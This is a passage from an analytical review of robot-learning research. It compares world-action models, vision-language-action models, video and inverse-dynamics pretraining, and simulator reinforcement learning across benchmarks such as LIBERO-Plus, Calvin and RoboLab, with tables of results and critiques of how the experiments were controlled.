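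The VLA on its own, ABot-M0, succeeded on 80.5% of LIBERO-Plus tasks, and World Pilot on 84.7%. Adding only the encoded scene raised success by 3.2 points, and adding only the plan raised it by 2.6. Lin and colleagues also tried the encoded scene from Cosmos-Predict, which lacked Cosmos Policy's further training on actions. That still raised success by 2.1 points on LIBERO-Plus, and by 8.7 points on RoboCasa's kitchen tasks. Video prediction alone could therefore provide most of the encoded scene's benefit.

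LIBERO-Plus changes one aspect of the tests at a time, so it can show where the forecast helps. It also allows a comparison of the VLA and the WAM when each works alone:

| What changed | ABot-M0 (VLA) | Cosmos Policy (WAM) | World Pilot (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 60.4% | 69.6% | 82.8% |
| Robot's starting state | 67.9% | 51.0% | 60.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 86.4% | 89.6% | 87.2% |
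| Lighting | 96.2% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| Background | 91.6% | 85.7% | 96.4% |
| Image noise | 86.4% | 87.3% | 93.6% |
| Object layout | 82.6% | 83.7% | 80.5% |
| All changes | 80.5% | 79.7% | 84.7% |

The largest gain by far came under changes in camera position, with smaller gains under changes in lighting, background and noise. These changes affect how a scene looks, not what an action does to it. World Pilot did worse than the VLA alone when the robot or the objects started somewhere else, which required a different movement. Lin and colleagues attribute the camera result to the variety of viewpoints in video. That seems right, but learning from varied viewpoints is a different benefit from knowledge of dynamics. The base version of VLANeXt, which uses a VLM and no video model, scored 83.9% on the same benchmark, although its researchers trained it separately for each suite.

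Neither type of model was more robust overall on its own. On RoboCasa, however, the WAM alone scored 67.1%, higher than both the combination (65.5%) and the VLA (54.0%).

The real-robot results favour the combination much more strongly. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned each system on 100 demonstrations of each of four tasks, such as folding a towel and closing a container. They then made two changes to each task, such as a new towel or a lid in a different pose, and ran 20 trials of each version. Averaging their figures gives:

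| System | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 43% | 11% |
| ABot-M0 (VLA) | 60% | 19% |
| Cosmos Policy (WAM) | 60% | 20% |
| World Pilot (both) | 81% | 66% |

Here again, the WAM alone was no more robust than the VLA alone. Together they did more than three times as well on the changed tasks, which suggests that they make different mistakes. Every system used the same robot demonstrations, but World Pilot has more parameters because it runs a second model, which had its own training. Pairing the VLA with another VLA of similar size would have shown how much of the gain depends on video. It is also unclear why the same method gained 4 points in simulation and over 40 on a real arm.

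### Training on the action between two frames

Video still lacks action labels. *Disentangled Robot Learning via Separate Forward and Inverse Dynamics Pretraining* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents one response, a system called DeFI that uses videos of people and robots to train forward prediction and action inference separately, and learns its own labels for the actions.

The forward half is a video generator that learns to remove noise. Its loss is

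$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forward}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(z^{(s)}, s, o_t, \ell) \rVert^2,$$

where $z^{(s)}$ is the encoded future with noise at level $s$, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of that noise. Despite the name "forward dynamics", the inputs are the current image $o_t$ and the instruction $\ell$, with no action among them.

The inverse half receives features of two frames about a second apart, $e_t$ and $e_{t+n}$. An encoder has to summarise the change between them using a small, fixed set of codes, and this summary serves as a latent action. A decoder then uses it to predict the features of the second frame, $\hat{e}_{t+n}$. Apart from terms that train the codes, the loss is

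$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inverse}} = \lVert e_{t+n} - \hat{e}_{t+n} \rVert^2.$$

The set of codes has to be small, or the encoder could pass the whole second frame through it. Qiu and colleagues used a trained model to label video with descriptions of actions, but this method needs no labels. *VLANeXt Family* describes the decoder in models of this type as combining the latent action with the first frame. That makes the decoder a small version of $p(s' \mid s, a)$, closer to the missing rule for predicting an action's effects than DeFI's forward dynamics model is. Its actions are codes, though, and fine-tuning on robot data still has to connect them to motor commands.

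On Calvin, DeFI completed an average of 4.51 tasks out of five, compared with 3.97 for π0.5. The two differ in size, architecture and training data, so this says little about the losses. More useful are the versions of DeFI that each skipped one part of the pretraining:

| Version | Tasks completed in a row |
|---|---|
| Full pretraining | 4.51 |
| No pretraining of the inverse half | 4.16 |
| No pretraining of the forward half | 3.28 |
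| Forward half pretrained without videos of people | 4.19 |

These versions share the same design and final training, though the fuller ones had seen more data. Even the version in the third row started from Stable Video Diffusion, a generator trained on general video. General video was not enough, and most of the recovery, from 3.28 to 4.19, came from footage of robots, including recordings from Calvin itself. Familiarity with the test's kind of scene may explain much of that gain, as it may for the encoder that improved when researchers injected action information into it. No version learned captions from the same footage.

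DeFI did worse than TraceVLA, an ordinary VLA, at opening and closing drawers in SimplerEnv, succeeding in 38.6% of trials compared with 57.0%. Zhang and colleagues think DeFI's frozen forward half kept predicting realistic images for a simulated scene, which caused errors in the inverse half.

The most direct way to supply actions is to record them. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do*, start from the idea that a robot needs language to learn what to do but not to learn how to move. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-3B pairs of successive images from robot recordings, without instructions, and trained it to output the movement in between:

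$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ID}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(o_t, o_{t+1}) - a_t \rVert^2$$

Afterwards, they replaced the second image with an instruction and trained the model on ordinary demonstrations.

The simulated version used 20,000 recordings of tasks unrelated to the test, followed by 5,000 demonstrations. It scored 33.3% on SimplerEnv, and the same model without the first stage scored 23.2%. Those figures average success at grasping and success at the whole task. On whole tasks alone, the rates were 20.8% and 14.5%, and nearly all the improvement came from one task, putting a spoon on a cloth. π0, fine-tuned on the same 5,000 demonstrations, scored 40.1%, although the paper's abstract describes its method as matching models trained on over a million demonstrations.

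For the real robot, the recordings came from 30 hours of random play. A program steered the arm between safe positions and made it descend if it had hovered too long, so that it would bump into things, and a person occasionally rearranged the objects. With 200 demonstrations per task, adding the play recordings raised average success from 9% to 28% at putting a carrot on a plate, and from 21% to 61% at pushing a pumpkin. These averages include tests with clutter, a new tablecloth and a moved camera. When the camera moved, the policy trained without play never succeeded, and neither did NORA, a VLA pretrained on about a million demonstrations. The policy trained with play succeeded 15% of the time on the carrot task and 25% on the pumpkin task.

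The versions with and without the first stage had the same model size and demonstrations, but different amounts of robot data. The comparison lacks a model trained on the same recordings with a different task, such as describing them. The gripper's movement is also usually visible in the two images, so a model can reduce the loss by working out $a_t$ from that movement, whether or not it detects what happened to the carrot. It would then learn skills useful for control but little about the consequences of actions.

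The failures on the real robot fit this account. Shi and colleagues classify about a quarter of them as poor execution, such as a slipping grasp. In the rest, the robot either moved well but pursued the wrong goal, for example by picking up a different fruit, or lost track of the task. Training on movements had not taught the model which object the instruction referred to.

### Practice in simulators

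A model that acts and sees the results gets complete transitions, including ones caused by its own mistakes. *ERA* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B this way in EmbodiedBench's household (ALFRED) and robot-arm environments. At each turn the model describes the scene, reflects on what has happened, plans and acts. The simulator rewards it for finishing the task and for reaching intermediate goals, and penalises moves such as trying to pick up an object when its hand is already full.

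Alongside the policy, training fits a function $V(x)$ that estimates how much reward is still to come from situation $x$. The surprise after each turn is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$ slightly discounts the future. Say the model pushes the kitchen drawer when $V$ is 0.5. The drawer jams, the reward is zero, and $V$ drops to 0.3. Ignoring the discount, $\delta_t$ is −0.2, so training makes that push less likely in similar situations. The model learns from a consequence, but nothing requires it to predict the jam or to know that the spoon caused it. The only forecast in this calculation is a single number.

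Chen and colleagues let the model practise on three groups of tasks in each environment and held back two others, which test common sense and spatial instructions. As a comparison, they also ran an earlier reinforcement learning method, VAGEN, from the same starting point:

| Training | Household, practised | Household, held back | Arm, practised | Arm, held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared on examples, no practice | 62.0% | 47.0% | 45.1% | 32.3% |
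| ERA's practice added | 68.7% | 60.0% | 51.4% | 43.8% |
| VAGEN's practice added | 66.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 9.4% |

With ERA's method, the gains were larger on tasks the model had not practised, which is consistent with it having learned something general. But when VAGEN's method gave the same model, prepared in the same way, the same kind of experience, scores on unpractised tasks became much worse. Seeing the consequences of actions is therefore not enough by itself, and much depends on how training assigns credit for them. The unpractised tasks came from the same simulators as the practised ones, so they test transfer to new instructions but not to new surroundings.

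Without preparation, the 3-billion-parameter model scored zero both before and after reinforcement learning, presumably because it never did anything that earned a reward. The preparation relied heavily on text, including GPT-4o's explanations of each step and exercises such as filling in a missing action in a list. When Chen and colleagues prepared the model on bare recordings of actions instead, reinforcement learning raised its score on the held-back household tasks only from 32% to 36%. Text about actions therefore seems to have helped the model learn more from acting, which is evidence against the view that descriptions teach a model nothing about acting.

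In *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds*, Bredis, Dereka and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer to tasks that differ more from the training tasks. They call current VLMs "strong describers but weak actors" and trained Qwen2-VL-7B in one lightweight simulator at a time, such as a set of plain 3D rooms or an online shop. The model wrote commands like "turn_left 15" and received rewards mostly at the end of each episode. One run of 50,000 steps took 20 hours on a single processor.

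After practice on household tasks, the model's score on BALROG, a collection of video games, rose from 3.9% to 6.0%. This is a 50% relative improvement, as Bredis and colleagues report, but the margins of error are about one point on each score and slightly overlap. They also report relative gains of 5% on the hardest part of a spatial planning test and 2% on a test of using websites, with no loss in general image understanding. The model's size did not change, but its scores are compared only with those of the original model. A fairer comparison would have been with a copy trained on captioned screenshots from the same simulators. Without it, the results are weak evidence that practice in one environment teaches rules that hold in others.

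A small experiment with Atomic-WAM better isolates the effect of training on consequences. In this system, a VLM describes the next movement in words, such as how to approach a particular object, and a WAM carries it out. Shi and colleagues (not the team that used random play) compared two rewards for training the VLM by reinforcement learning. The first depended only on whether the proposed movement was a sensible next step. The second also depended on whether the robot then managed to do it. Success on RoboLab, a benchmark of 120 simulated tasks, was 36.7% before this training, 34.2% after training with the first reward, and 39.2% after training with the second.

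Both versions used the same model, starting point and practice tasks, and only the second reward contained information about outcomes. This is close to the comparison needed to test the argument. The five-point difference is based on 360 attempts per version, so it could be partly luck. The second reward also taught the model what one particular WAM can carry out, as much as how objects behave.

### Do video models follow instructions less well?

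Shi and colleagues developed Atomic-WAM to address the opposite weakness in video models. They argue that video generators get little practice at turning a request into a choice of objects and movements, because the text that accompanies training clips mostly describes what is visible. To follow the instruction "Put the red things in the bin", a model has to work out which things are red, which to take first and how to hold it. In their view, video pretraining teaches a model how things move but too little about what instructions mean, which image-text pretraining teaches well.

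RoboLab can test this, because each task has a default instruction and a vaguer one that leaves more for the robot to work out. If WAMs were worse at interpreting language, vague instructions should hurt them more than they hurt VLAs. These are the WAMs and VLAs on the leaderboard that succeeded more than 10% of the time with default instructions:

| Policy | Type | Default instruction | Vague instruction | Share of success kept |
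|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos3-Nano | WAM | 36.8% | 20.6% | 56% |
| DreamZero | WAM | 25.7% | 14.9% | 58% |
| Cosmos3-Edge | WAM | 22.9% | 15.4% | 67% |
| BiMind v0.1 | VLA | 33.3% | 30.2% | 91% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 15.2% | 54% |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 15.5% | 9.2% | 59% |

Vague instructions hurt π0.5 and π0-FAST about as much as they hurt the WAMs. Only BiMind, whose weights are not public, held up well. The policies differ in size and training data, so the table can't prove that the two kinds of pretraining are equally good for language. It does suggest that poor grounding of instructions is a general weakness of robot policies and isn't specific to video models. Robot training can damage the link between words and objects in a VLA, as it did in π0, so the VLA may not keep much of the advantage of starting from a VLM.

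Adding explicit reasoning in language did help. Atomic-WAM's success rate was 39.6% with default instructions and 31.6% with vague ones, or 80% as high. To check where the gain came from, Shi and colleagues retrained Cosmos3-Nano's policy on the same robot recordings with their own smaller computing budget, which gave 30.0% with default instructions. Describing each movement in words raised this to 32.5%, and adding details about where the gripper should touch the object raised it to 36.7%. These descriptions are a kind of caption, but they cover contact and movement, which ordinary image-text pairs seldom mention.

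They also replaced the trained VLM with an agent based on GPT-5.6-Sol, a general model with no robot training, and left the WAM unchanged. On 64 of the tasks, the trained VLM completed 23 and the general model 33. That is a considerable improvement, although Shi and colleagues call the benefit of stronger reasoning limited. When the agent could also backtrack after a bad result and try a different movement, it completed 50. Backtracking seems to have meant restoring an earlier state of the simulator, which a real robot could not do.
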